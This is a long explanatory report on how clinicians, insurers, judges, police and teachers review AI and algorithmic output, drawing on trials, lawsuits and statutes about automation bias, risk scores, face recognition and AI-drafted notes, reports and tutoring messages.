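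A 20-hour course did not make the doctors in this trial immune to the AI's errors. Because every participant had taken the course, the trial can't show whether it helped. It also can't show whether doctors with a half-faulty assistant do worse than doctors with none, because no group worked without AI.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, released in June 2026, reports a trial of a remedy. In the trial, 72 physicians trained in AI assessed six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, again with planted errors in three. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical rating and a coloured traffic light. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher (1.4 to 13.9) than the other half.

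The traffic-light rating was more than a nudge. It came from three language models from different families, so it gave the physicians new evidence about whether each recommendation was right. They may have been no more sceptical than the control group, only better informed. A hospital could provide such ratings cheaply, but they would help less with errors that all the models share.

Planted errors make harm easy to measure, but they may differ from the mistakes a model makes by itself. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) studied natural mistakes. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. In about half of them, an assistant built on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini listened and displayed possible diagnoses. The doctors' top three diagnoses included the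 right one in 74.6 per cent of consultations with the assistant and 62.3 per cent of those without it. Consultations with the assistant took 10.7 per cent longer.

The assistant also ran unseen in the other consultations, so the researchers could count how often doctors made the same mistake without seeing its suggestion. When the assistant was wrong, 55.8 per cent of the diagnoses by doctors who saw its suggestion matched it, compared with 38.8 per cent of those by doctors who did not. The difference was not statistically significant, and the second figure is a reason not to treat every shared error as automation bias, since some cases mislead both doctors and software. One of the study's three researchers works for the assistant's manufacturer. The doctors in the comparison group could not look anything up, which probably made the assistant look better by comparison.

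Doctors also received wrong advice before they used AI. Sánchez cites a 2021 experiment in which the same incorrect advice reduced physicians' accuracy about as much whether they thought it came from an AI system or a human expert.

In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested whether doctors learn from results. They recruited doctors online and showed them 60 fictitious patients, whom an AI system had supposedly classified as highly or barely sensitive to a new drug. The study did not use a language model. The labels were meaningless because, whatever the label, 70 per cent of patients recovered with the drug and 20 per cent without it. The doctors learned the outcome after each decision.

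The 105 doctors in the first experiment treated 89 per cent of the "highly sensitive" patients but 56 per cent of the others. At those rates, about 65 per cent of the first group and 48 per cent of the second would recover, so the doctors' choices made the false labels look accurate. The doctors rated the drug's effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for "highly sensitive" patients and 51 for the rest, when the correct rating for both was 50. A reviewer who acts on a score and then watches the outcome can easily make the same mistake. To test the labels, a doctor would have to compare treated patients in one group with treated patients in the other.

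### Ignored warnings in Kenyan clinics

Simulated cases omit the pressure of other patients waiting to be seen. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports a trial conducted during real patient visits at 16 clinics in and around Nairobi between April and July 2025. Most care there comes from clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and see patients on their own. The researchers randomly assigned 103 of them to work with or without AI Consult, a tool that checks their notes during the visit and shows a red alert for anything it classifies as incorrect or harmful.

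Michigan Public (2026) describes one such case and identifies the model as OpenAI's GPT-4o. A clinical officer called Njeri heard a whoosh through her stethoscope while examining an infant. She credits the tool with prompting her to refer the child to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. She said that on any other day the child "would have just gone home".

Across 9,691 patients, the effect was too small to detect. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 per cent of patients in the AI group and 2.0 per cent in the other group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds ratio was 0.77 (0.55 to 1.08) in favour of the AI group. This means about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, but the data are also compatible with no benefit. An independent review found no sign that the tool had harmed anyone.

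Experts also examined 1,000 pieces of advice that came with red alerts. They rated 918 as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 42 as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. The clinical officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The experts were judging from records and may have missed good reasons that a clinician had at the time, but they considered the officers' response justified in only 284 cases.

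Doctors in Qazi's trial accepted too much bad advice, while clinicians in Kenya left a lot of good advice unused. The setting may explain much of the difference. A doctor working on a written case can adopt a suggestion without extra work, but a clinical officer who accepts a red alert may have to re-examine the patient, order a test or change a prescription in a visit that typically lasts 11 minutes. A hospital that responded to the laboratory trials by training its staff to distrust AI could therefore lead them to ignore even more good advice.

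The Kenyan results also show why measures based on clinical records can mislead. An earlier study at the same clinics, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), found that clinicians with the tool made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors than those without it. In the randomised trial, experts again rated the AI group's notes, diagnoses and treatment plans more highly. But better records did not lead to a measurable difference in how patients fared, at least within two weeks and in clinics where treatment seldom failed.

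### Notes and messages that AI drafts

AI Consult reviews what a clinician has written. In many hospitals, AI instead drafts a note or a reply to a patient, and the clinician reviews it before signing or sending it. A note may contain dozens of statements that the clinician has to check individually, and the clinician also has to remember the visit well enough to notice what the draft leaves out.

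Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’* reports that attending physicians at NYU Langone, a New York health system, rated AI-drafted notes as more complete than clinicians' notes and about as concise and coherent. A note can be complete and well written and still contain a wrong dose. Dr Small, who spoke for the project, said that busy people easily copy and paste without realising what an error or two may lead to later. The health system plans a randomised trial to measure the quality of notes and the time doctors spend on them.

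In a 2025 simulation by Biro, Handley and colleagues, 20 primary care doctors reviewed AI-drafted replies to patient messages, four of which contained planted errors. On average, the doctors missed about two thirds of the errors, and they sent between 35 and 45 per cent of the faulty drafts unchanged. The simulation was small, and doctors might do better with patients they know, but the result is still poor given that the reviewers had the correct information available.

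An error in a note can also spread, whereas a cancer missed at one screening may be found at the next. If a note wrongly says that a patient has no allergies, a colleague who reads it a month later has no reason to suspect that a language model wrote it, and may copy the error into the next note.

### From software flag to signed denial

An American health insurer can refuse payment before treatment, when a doctor asks for prior authorisation, or afterwards, when the doctor or hospital submits a claim. Software may compare these requests and claims with the insurer's rules and approve those that fit. Staff, often nurses, review much of the rest. If the insurer wants to refuse payment because the treatment is not medically necessary, a doctor on its staff, usually called a medical director, signs the denial. The patient receives a letter and can appeal.

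The medical director does not see approved claims, so an override can only turn a refusal into a payment. This one-directional review, described earlier, prevents wrongful denials only if the director examines the refused claims.

In March 2023, the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at Cigna often denied claims without opening the patients' files. Cigna's system PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", checked whether the diagnosis on a claim was one for which the company would pay for the procedure. When it was not, doctors signed the denials in batches. According to company records, they denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total.

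Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that PxDx was a simple code-matching tool and not AI, that it sped up payment for routine services, and that it denied nobody care, since the patients had already been treated. The last point is true of claims reviewed after treatment, but a patient whose claim is denied can still get the bill. Whether PxDx counts as AI makes no difference to the quality of the review, because a simple rule can be wrong about an unusual patient as easily as a neural network can.

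Patients sued Cigna in federal court in California (*Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*). In March 2025, the judge dismissed some claims and let others continue.

UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth used a tool called nH Predict to estimate how long an older patient would need care in a nursing home or rehabilitation unit after leaving hospital. In *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, filed in Minnesota in November 2023, families allege that the company used these estimates to override doctors and stop paying for care that patients still needed. The health news site STAT reported that managers told staff to keep patients' stays within 1 per cent of the predicted length. Under such a target, an employee can read every file carefully and still have no real power to depart from the prediction.

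The complaint alleges that nH Predict has an error rate of 90 per cent. That figure is the share of appealed denials that were later reversed, and only about 0.2 per cent of patients appeal, according to the complaint. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the error rate among all denials could be far lower, but the appeals can't show whether it is. UnitedHealth replied that the tool is a guide to the care a patient may need and does not make coverage decisions, which it said follow the federal Medicare criteria and the terms of the plan.

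In February 2025, the court dismissed most of the families' claims but let those for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith proceed. UnitedHealth had told members in its plan documents that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions, so the court could consider whether they did. Neither the Minnesota ruling nor the California one decided whether the allegations were true.

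### What California and Arizona require of the reviewer

California's SB 1120, in effect since January 2025, applies to insurers' use of any "artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool", including systems too simple to be considered AI. Such a tool may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may make that decision. The reviewer must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. The tool must also use the patient's own information, not only data about groups.

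Arizona's HB 2175, in force since July 2026, requires an insurer's medical director to individually review any denial of a claim or prior authorisation on grounds of medical necessity before the insurer issues it. The director must exercise independent medical judgement and may not rely solely on recommendations from any other source.

Both laws appear to forbid what ProPublica described, since a doctor who signs a batch of denials without opening a file has not considered any patient's history or reviewed each case individually. But neither law sets a minimum time for a review or a maximum number of cases per day. An insurer could have its doctors open each file for ten seconds and claim to comply, and a regulator would need the system's logs to dispute that claim.

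Insurers could handle the volume by using more doctors, and the cost need not be prohibitive. Reviewing 300,000 denials at one minute each would take 5,000 hours, or about 14 doctors working full time for two months. At five minutes each, it would take about 72 doctors. An insurer could also set its software to deny fewer claims, which would be cheaper still if a doctor who read the claims properly would reverse many of the denials.

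The laws also leave out many patients. Federal law largely exempts employers' self-funded health plans from state insurance rules, and private Medicare plans, such as those in the UnitedHealth case, are regulated mainly by the federal government. In 2024, the federal Medicare agency told those plans that they may use an algorithm to help predict a patient's needs but must base a decision to end care on that patient's own condition. The agency did not specify how long anyone must spend assessing that condition.

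## Review of AI output in courts, probation and policing

A judge will probably find out if a defendant released before trial misses a court date or commits another crime, but never learns whether a defendant kept in jail could have been released safely. This is called the *selective labels problem*, and it hides mistaken detentions from judges and from researchers who want to know whether judges are right to override a risk score.

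The law nearly always lets judges, probation officers and police officers depart from an AI system's output. They may still hesitate to do so, for example because they could be blamed if a released defendant hurts someone, or because correcting a software-drafted report takes time.

### How a risk score reaches the judge

Soon after an arrest, an American judge decides whether the defendant can go home on a promise to return or must first pay bail. Many courts give the judge a score that estimates how risky release would be. Some scores are simple enough to work out by hand. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) reproduces the form that Kentucky used from March 2011 to July 2013. It has 12 yes/no questions and a maximum of 24 points. A total of 0 to 5 means low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 to 24 high.

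A defendant with another case pending gets 7 points. Suppose he also has no verified local address, a past misdemeanour conviction and a history of drug abuse, at 2 points each. His total is 13, which is moderate risk. If he also cannot show a means of support, he gets one more point and becomes high risk. Kentucky's judges saw only the category, so they could not tell a defendant who scored 13 from one who scored 6.

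More than 40 jurisdictions use the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), according to MDRC's *Evaluation of Pretrial Justice System Reforms That Use the Public Safety Assessment*. The foundation Arnold Ventures paid researchers to develop it. The PSA uses nine factors covering age, the current charge and criminal history, but not race or gender. It gives separate scores from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing court and the risk of a new crime, and a yes/no flag for the risk of violent crime. The formula is the same everywhere, but each jurisdiction has its own framework for turning the scores into a recommendation, so local officials decide how much risk is acceptable.

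The judge remains free to disagree with the recommendation of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). Urban Milwaukee's *Algorithms Can Decide Pre-Trial Jail* describes a hearing in Dane County, Wisconsin, for a man accused of attacking his fiancée. The prosecution wanted $300 in cash, and the defence wanted a signature bond, which requires no payment in advance. The court commissioner, a judicial officer who handles first hearings, called it "a close call" and followed the PSA's recommendation of a signature bond.

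### The randomised trial in Dane County

Researchers at Harvard Law School's Access to Justice Lab tested whether the PSA improved such decisions. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, the commissioner and both lawyers received it in half of first hearings. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) explains that the allocation was effectively random because court staff numbered the cases in order of arrival. The researchers then followed the defendants for two years.

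*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports the final results. Commissioners moved modestly towards the recommendations. Among defendants who scored 5 out of 6 for new crime, 45 per cent received a signature bond when the commissioner saw the PSA and 58 per cent when the commissioner did not. Bail of $500 or less accounted for most of the difference.

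These changes did not measurably affect any of the outcomes the county cared about. Defendants committed new crimes in 28 per cent of cases with the PSA and 27 per cent without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Missed court dates, violent crime, days in jail and measures of racial fairness did not differ significantly either.

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed 1,891 cases from the trial's interim data. Harvard Gazette's *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) describes the analysis as one judge's track record, so the results may not hold for other judges. The judge's decisions differed from the recommendation in about 30 per cent of cases when the judge did not see it and about 25 per cent when the judge did. Seeing the recommendation did not make the decisions measurably more accurate. A decision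 counted as accurate if the judge required cash bail from someone who would have misbehaved on a signature bond, or gave a signature bond to someone who would not have.

Following the PSA every time would have led to more unnecessary cash bail than the judge's decisions did, especially for non-white defendants. Ben-Michael and colleagues also gave the PSA's inputs to Llama 3, an open-weight language model from 2024, and its recommendations were also harsher than the judge's decisions. How much this counts against the PSA depends on how bad unnecessary bail is. For missed court dates, the judge's decisions were clearly better only if requiring cash from someone who would have turned up is at least 1.63 times as bad as releasing someone who does not. Below that ratio, neither the judge nor the PSA was clearly better.

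Danser and colleagues offer two tentative explanations for the lack of effect: the PSA did not separate risky defendants from safe ones very well, and bail itself deterred few people. They estimate that only about 5 per cent of defendants would misbehave on a signature bond but not on cash bail, and that the rest would behave the same way whatever the commissioner decided.

The second explanation applies to risk scores in general, because they predict what a person will do if released, not how bail would change that. In *Triage Score*, Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026) sort defendants into four groups: those who would not offend with or without bail, those who would offend only without bail, those who would offend only with bail, and those who would offend either way. Bail prevents crime only in the second group. But a perfectly accurate score would be high for both the second and fourth groups,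 because both would offend if released without bail, so a judge who trusts it could still set bail that prevents no crime.

### Harsher judges in Utah

Imai and colleagues apply this idea to data from a similar trial in four Utah counties, covering 9,855 first arrests. The judges decided from files, without a hearing, so neither the defendant nor a defence lawyer could point out an error or explain a missed court date. The judges read the charges, a paragraph or two from the arresting officer, any criminal records they chose to look up and, in a random half of cases, the PSA.

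The Dane County judge was usually more lenient than the PSA, but Utah's judges were much harsher. They required cash when the PSA recommended release, or would have, in 52.7 per cent of cases without the PSA and 46.1 per cent of cases with it. The share of defendants released without cash bail rose from about 18 to 24 per cent. This suggests that the same tool can make harsh judges more lenient as well as making lenient ones harsher, but these are raw counts, and a decision not to require cash does not always get a defendant out of jail.

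The best evidence of fewer detentions comes from places that changed several rules at once. MDRC, a research organisation, found that Mecklenburg County in North Carolina released more defendants after it introduced the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) together with other reforms, without a rise in missed court dates or new charges. The PSA may have given officials the confidence to make those reforms, but the study can't show how much it contributed.

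### Who takes the blame for a release

In June 2011, Kentucky's legislature recommended release without money bail for every defendant with a low or moderate risk score. About 90 per cent of cases fell into those categories, yet judges had been releasing only 32 per cent of these defendants without money bail. A judge could still require money bail but had to give a reason.

In a 2018 study, law professor Megan Stevenson found that release without bail rose by 13 percentage points in the months after risk assessment became mandatory, but that more than half of the gain had disappeared by early 2016 as judges returned to their old habits (The Intercept, 2020). She also found that far fewer defendants got out of jail than the change in bail decisions suggested, and that missed court dates and pretrial crime increased slightly.

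The economist Alex Albright separated the effect of the recommendation from that of the score. Defendants with 13 and 14 points are almost equally risky, but only those with 13 got a recommendation of release. Judges already had the risk categories before the law changed, so a new gap between the two groups must come mainly from the recommendation. In one version of the paper, Albright estimates that the recommendation raised lenient decisions in marginal cases by 30 to 40 per cent, while McKay, describing the research, puts the increase at 50 per cent.

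Albright argues that the recommendation made mistakes less damaging to the judge, because the judge could point to the legislature if a released defendant committed a crime. This suggests that a court wanting more releases might achieve more by protecting judges who follow a recommendation than by buying a more accurate score. But that protection would also discourage judges from departing from a recommendation that is wrong for a particular defendant.

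Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that shortly before facing re-election, judges became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their behaviour returned to normal soon after the vote. Pretrial misconduct changed little, so the extra detentions seem to have done more to protect the judges than the public.

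### Whether judges' overrides help

Judges often override release recommendations. *Judging Risk* cites a federal court's finding that judges in Harris County, Texas, departed from them up to 66 per cent of the time. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, provides the strongest evidence that judges should override less often. It reports that 90 per cent of the judges studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of these judges' overrides were no better than random.

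The studies differ in judges, places and method, which may explain why this result seems to contradict the Dane County finding. The Dane County judge may also be one of the minority who override well. Averages obscure how much judges differ, which is the most useful finding here. A court that ended all overrides would also lose the good ones.

Evidence on racial disparities is just as mixed:

- In Dane County, the judge's decisions led to less unnecessary bail for non-white defendants than the PSA alone would have, although giving judges the PSA changed no measure of fairness.
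- In Kentucky, Albright found that the lenient recommendations widened the gap in lenient bail between Black and white defendants with identical scores, because some judges followed them more than others. Stevenson found no effect on racial disparities in detention once she allowed for regional trends.
- In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, the 10 per cent of judges whose overrides beat the algorithm were fairer than it as well as more accurate.

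A formula gives two people with the same record the same score, and supporters of risk scores argue that the scores make decisions more consistent. Albright's result shows why the decisions may still be inconsistent. If judges in mostly white areas accept the recommendations and judges in areas with more Black defendants do not, a race-neutral recommendation increases inequality. A court could check for this by comparing how often each judge overrides the recommendation for defendants with the same score.

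### What *State v. Loomis* requires at sentencing

At sentencing, the judge may read a risk score in a report prepared by a probation or corrections officer. In Wisconsin, the report on Eric Loomis included scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool, which rated him at high risk of reoffending. The judge mentioned the scores when he ruled out probation and sentenced Loomis to six years in prison. Loomis argued that the use of the scores violated his right to due process, partly because the company that made COMPAS kept its formula secret.

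The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence in 2016 but limited how judges may use such scores. A judge may not use a score to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be. A judge may consider it when deciding whether someone can safely serve a sentence in the community, but it may not be the determining factor. The judge must also explain which other factors independently support the sentence.

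The court required the officer's report to include written warnings to the judge that the formula is secret, that nobody had validated the tool on Wisconsin's population, and that some studies suggest it may disproportionately classify minority offenders as high risk. The report must also state that such tools need constant monitoring and updating, and that corrections officials originally used this one for decisions about treatment and supervision, not sentencing.

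Under these rules, a judge who has seen a high score can still list the seriousness of the offence and the defendant's record as independent reasons for the sentence, and nobody can tell whether the score added a year to it. Like the general advice about automation bias discussed earlier, the warnings urge caution but don't help a judge find an error in a particular defendant's score. *Loomis* also binds only Wisconsin's courts.

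A probation officer has more direct control over a score, because the officer often enters the answers and can ask to override the resulting level of supervision. Some services require a supervisor to approve the override. In a Canadian study of people convicted of sexual offences, Wormith, Hogg and Guzzo (2012) found that officers mostly used overrides to raise the risk level, and that this made the predictions less accurate. An officer is more likely to face questions over someone who reoffends under light supervision than over someone who was supervised more strictly than necessary.

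### From a list of faces to an arrest

One of the two ways police use face recognition is to search for a suspect after a crime. An examiner uploads an image, such as a still from a shop camera, and software compares it with a database of custody or driving licence photographs and returns a *candidate list* of faces ranked by similarity. The examiner can select one as a lead or reject them all. Many systems return a list even when the culprit is not in the database, so the top candidate may be the innocent person who looks most like the image.

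A detective decides what to do with a lead from facial recognition. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in front of his family on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop. A search had matched a poor-quality still with the photo on his old driving licence. The detective put the licence photo in a line-up and showed it to a security contractor who had seen only video of the theft. She picked Williams, and he spent about 30 hours in custody.

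The line-up repeated the first check, though it looked like a second one. Software had selected Williams because he resembled the man in the video, and someone who had watched the same video then made the same comparison. Even a real eyewitness is likely to choose an innocent person whom software has picked from millions for resembling the culprit.

In 2023, Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff for a carjacking when she was eight months pregnant, although nobody had described the suspect as pregnant. In 2025, New York police arrested Trevis Williams for indecent exposure although he was about eight inches taller than the man the victim had described. In both cases, the victim had picked the wrong person from a line-up after a face recognition search. The police had evidence against the match but gave it too little weight.

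By January 2025, the Washington Post had counted at least eight wrongful arrests in the United States after face recognition matches. Most of those arrested were Black. The real number is unknown because police often don't tell defendants that they used the technology. The number of searches is also unknown, so these cases show how the checks on matches fail but can't be used to estimate how often they do.

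Detroit settled Robert Williams's lawsuit in June 2024 and adopted stricter rules. Police may not arrest someone solely because of a face recognition result, or because of a line-up that directly follows one. They need independent, reliable evidence linking a person found this way to the crime before they can put that person in a line-up. Officers must be trained on the technology's risks, including its higher error rates for people of colour. The department also agreed to audit cases since 2017 in which it used face recognition to obtain an arrest warrant. Maryland passed a law the same year that forbids police to use a match as the sole basis for probable cause.

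Requiring independent evidence is a better safeguard than adding another examiner, who would see the same two similar faces. Phone records or a fingerprint can contradict a facial recognition match. But the rule makes police hold off on some correct matches until they find more evidence. Supporters of the technology point out that without it police might have no suspect at all, and Detroit's rules let them keep using it to generate leads.

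### Live alerts in London

Live face recognition gives an officer much less time. Cameras scan people walking past, and software compares each face with a watchlist. If the similarity exceeds a set threshold, nearby officers receive an alert with the two images. They compare the images and decide whether to approach. If they do, they can ask the person's name. They risk letting a wanted person walk away or, if the alert is false, stopping an innocent person in public.

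The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) records each deployment of live facial recognition in London. The table shows four deployments from early January, when the watchlist held about 16,800 people.

| Location | Duration | Faces seen | Alerts | False alerts | Arrests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ilford | 6h 00m | 18,285 | 12 | 0 | 7 |
| Harrow | 5h 06m | 15,810 | 11 | 0 | 4 |
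| Harlesden | 4h 51m | 5,940 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Hammersmith | 6h 14m | 20,955 | 8 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 22h 11m | 60,990 | 33 | 0 | 15 |

The officers received an alert about every 40 minutes, so they had time to consider each one. The force counted all 33 as correct, including one it had not confirmed. Fourteen led to no action. A correct match does not always justify an arrest. For example, someone may be on the list because of court conditions and be obeying them. Greater Manchester Police's *Live Facial Recognition Register of Deployments* (2026) records a day in December 2025 with 15 alerts, none false, and only one arrest.

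The four January deployments are too few to estimate how often alerts are false. Between September 2024 and September 2025, deployments led to 962 arrests, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025). The force's annual report lists ten false alerts from more than three million faces, according to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. If alerts led to arrests as often as in the four January deployments, officers received about 2,100 alerts that year, of which about 0.5 per cent were false. Even if every correct alert had led to an arrest, only about 1 per cent of alerts would have been false.

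The force prefers to quote a false alert rate of 0.0003 per cent, which is the number of false alerts divided by the number of faces scanned. This measures a passer-by's risk of being wrongly flagged. An officer deciding whether to stop someone needs to know the share of alerts that are false, which depends heavily on how many wanted people walk past. Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026) reports that the British Transport Police scanned more than 330,000 faces and got one alert, which was false. At a rate of 0.0003 per cent, or about one in 300,000, that many scans would be expected to produce about one false alert. The software may therefore have worked equally well for both forces, even though the only alert at the stations was false.

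At 0.5 per cent, an officer would see one false alert in roughly 140 hours of deployment. Reviewers tend to stop looking for errors when errors are this rare. The force says that no false alert led to an arrest that year, which suggests that officers caught the mistakes before the most serious harm. But a wrongful stop is also a harm. Shaun Thompson, a community worker whom the system wrongly flagged near London Bridge in 2024, says that officers held him for almost half an hour and asked for his fingerprints although he had shown them identification. He and the director of Big Brother Watch challenged the force's policy in court and lost. The Metropolitan Police welcomed the result in *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition*.

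Eight of the ten false alerts involved Black people. The force told the BBC that the sample was very small and the imbalance not statistically significant. Whether it was significant depends on what share of the people who walked past the cameras were Black. If the software treated everyone alike and half of them were Black, eight or more of ten false alerts would involve Black people about 5 per cent of the time. If a third were Black, this would happen about 0.3 per cent of the time. The small sample makes the size of any disparity uncertain, but it does not rule one out.

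### Police reports that software drafts

An officer who makes an arrest has to write a report, which prosecutors use to decide on charges. Most American criminal cases end in a guilty plea, so often nobody questions the officer about the report in court. In 2024 Axon, a large supplier of police body cameras, introduced Draft One, which transcribes the camera's audio and uses a language model to draft the report's narrative. The officer fills in missing details, edits the text and signs it.

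The officer has to do more than compare the draft with the recording. A microphone does not pick up a knife on a table, the smell of alcohol or a nod, and the transcript may attribute words to the wrong speaker. The officer must also make sure that any reason given for a search was the real reason at the time. In Heber City, Utah, *The Princess and the Frog* was playing in the background of a recording, and the draft stated that an officer had turned into a frog. That mistake is easy to catch, but an officer at the end of a shift could miss a sentence in which "I didn't hit him" has become "I hit him".

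An AI-drafted police report describes the conduct of the officer who is best placed to correct it. That officer has little reason to correct an error that makes a doubtful search look lawful. Reading a fluent draft before recalling the event may also change how the officer remembers it. Writing a few sentences from memory before opening the draft would reduce this risk, much as recording a diagnosis before seeing the AI's helps a doctor. Supervisors can return a report and prosecutors can reject it, but they usually did not witness the event. In 2024, prosecutors in King County, Washington, told police that they would not accept AI-drafted reports, because officers might swear to errors they had not noticed.

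The main argument for AI report-writing software is that it saves time. A sergeant in Heber City said it saved him six to eight hours a week. But in a randomised trial at the police department in Manchester, New Hampshire, Adams and colleagues (2024) found that AI assistance did not make report writing faster. If officers do save a lot of time, it matters whether they do so by typing less or by checking less.

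California's SB 524, in force since January 2026, requires police reports written fully or partly with AI to disclose this prominently and name each AI program used. The officer who prepared the report must sign to confirm that they have reviewed it and that the facts are true and correct. The police agency must keep the first AI draft for as long as it keeps the official report, along with a record of who used the software and which video and audio recordings it drew on. The draft does not count as the officer's statement. Utah passed a simpler law in 2025 that also requires disclosure and the author's confirmation that they have checked the report.

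The signature alone is a weak safeguard, since an officer can sign without reading. Keeping the first draft is more useful, because a defence lawyer can compare it with the signed report and the recording. If the signed report repeats an error from the draft, the lawyer has evidence that the officer did not check properly. The comparison will also show whether the officer changed an accurate sentence into a false one. A police department could compare hundreds of reports in the same way to learn how many errors its officers correct and how many they add, but SB 524 does not require it to.

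## Review of AI output in schools and universities

A teacher who uses AI to mark homework usually checks the proposed marks herself, changes those she disagrees with, and explains the results to pupils and parents. She is the system's user, case reviewer and translator at once. Hospitals employ radiologists whose main job is to read images, but schools seldom have anyone whose main job is to check AI output, even though the AI Act lists education as a high-risk area. The teacher's advantage over most radiologists is that she may have known the pupil for months and can ask him a question the next morning.

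### Tutors who approve every message

Eedi, a British maths platform, sets multiple-choice questions in which each wrong answer corresponds to a particular misconception. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi, 2025) reports a seven-week randomised trial on the platform in May and June 2025, with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 in five British secondary schools. When pupils got the first question on a topic wrong, 91 of them received a pre-written hint and the other 74 entered a text chat. The platform randomly assigned each chat either to a tutor working alone or to LearnLM, a Google model fine-tuned for teaching, with a tutor supervising.

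The 17 tutors were all qualified teachers. In the supervised chats, a tutor read each of LearnLM's drafts and could approve, edit or replace it before the pupil saw it. Pupils had been warned that tutors might use AI but could not tell which chats involved it.

Tutors approved 2,691 of LearnLM's 3,617 drafts, or 74.4 per cent, without any change. The often-quoted figure of 76.4 per cent also includes drafts in which the tutor changed only one or two characters, usually an emoji. Of the tutors' changes, 44.3 per cent adjusted the pace of the conversation, 33.6 per cent made a message clearer or more accurate, and 19.5 per cent adjusted its tone. LearnLM tended to keep asking questions after a pupil had found the answer and lost patience. Tutors also greeted pupils they had helped before, while LearnLM had no record of earlier chats. Tutors had good reason to override the drafts in these cases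 because they had information that the system lacked.

The researchers found no harmful content and five factual errors, or 0.1 per cent of all drafts. In one, LearnLM misquoted a pupil's answer about probability, and in another it wrote the word "triangle" in Chinese characters. But the tutors looked for errors only among the drafts they had edited or rewritten, so any error in a draft they approved unchanged would not have been counted. To find out how well the tutors reviewed, someone else would have to check a sample of the 2,691 approved drafts.

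The table shows how pupils did afterwards, adjusted for their earlier performance.

| | Pre-written hint | Tutor alone | LearnLM with a tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected the mistake on the second attempt | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| Got any later question on the topic right | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| Got the first question on the next topic right | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

Supervised LearnLM's 5.5-point advantage on the next topic over tutors working alone is uncertain, with a 95 per cent credible interval from −1.4 to 12.4 points. The trial is fairly good evidence that supervised AI can match experienced tutors in short maths exercises. It shows much less about the value of the supervision, because no pupils used LearnLM without it.

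The study also could not measure how much time the tutors saved. Fourteen of the 17 tutors said the most useful feature was being able to support several pupils at once. That is the main economic case for the arrangement, but a tutor with more chats open has less time to read each draft.

Another design makes it harder to approve a draft without thinking. Tutor CoPilot, developed at Stanford, offers the tutor three suggestions to choose from, edit or regenerate. Stanford SCALE's *Research Notes* describes a 2024 trial with 1,000 American primary school pupils. Pupils whose tutors had the tool were four percentage points more likely to master a topic, and the gain was up to nine points for those with less experienced or lower-rated tutors.

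*AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (2026) reports a randomised trial on a large undergraduate course in which teaching assistants could accept, edit or dismiss AI suggestions for comments on students' drafts. Their students wrote better final versions than students whose assistants had no AI suggestions. The suggestions could be too general when a student had nearly grasped an idea, so assistants added pointers of their own. One wrote, "you mention deadweight loss, but fail to really explain what it means."

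### From approving messages to answering calls for help

Eedi and Google began a larger trial in spring 2026. Brazão (2026) registered four groups in *Testing the efficacy of AI tutoring in secondary mathematics*: pre-written material, a human tutor, a supervised AI tutor, and a supervised AI tutor that also receives the pupil's history. According to Eedi's *Launched*, the final sample is 1,525 pupils in ten schools, who take a standardised maths test before and after the trial. Eedi promised results for summer 2026, but none appear to be public yet. Tutors review every message in both AI groups, so this trial will not isolate the effect of review either.

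A third Eedi trial relies on people much less. *Bridging the Gap* (Goel, 2026) registers the study for the 2026–27 school year, in 28 schools with about 15,000 pupils. The AI tutor opens a conversation after a wrong answer, and a human tutor joins when a pupil asks for help. The registration does not mention tutors approving individual messages. If they don't, the pupil has to notice the AI tutor's mistakes, which is hard for someone who has just misunderstood the topic.

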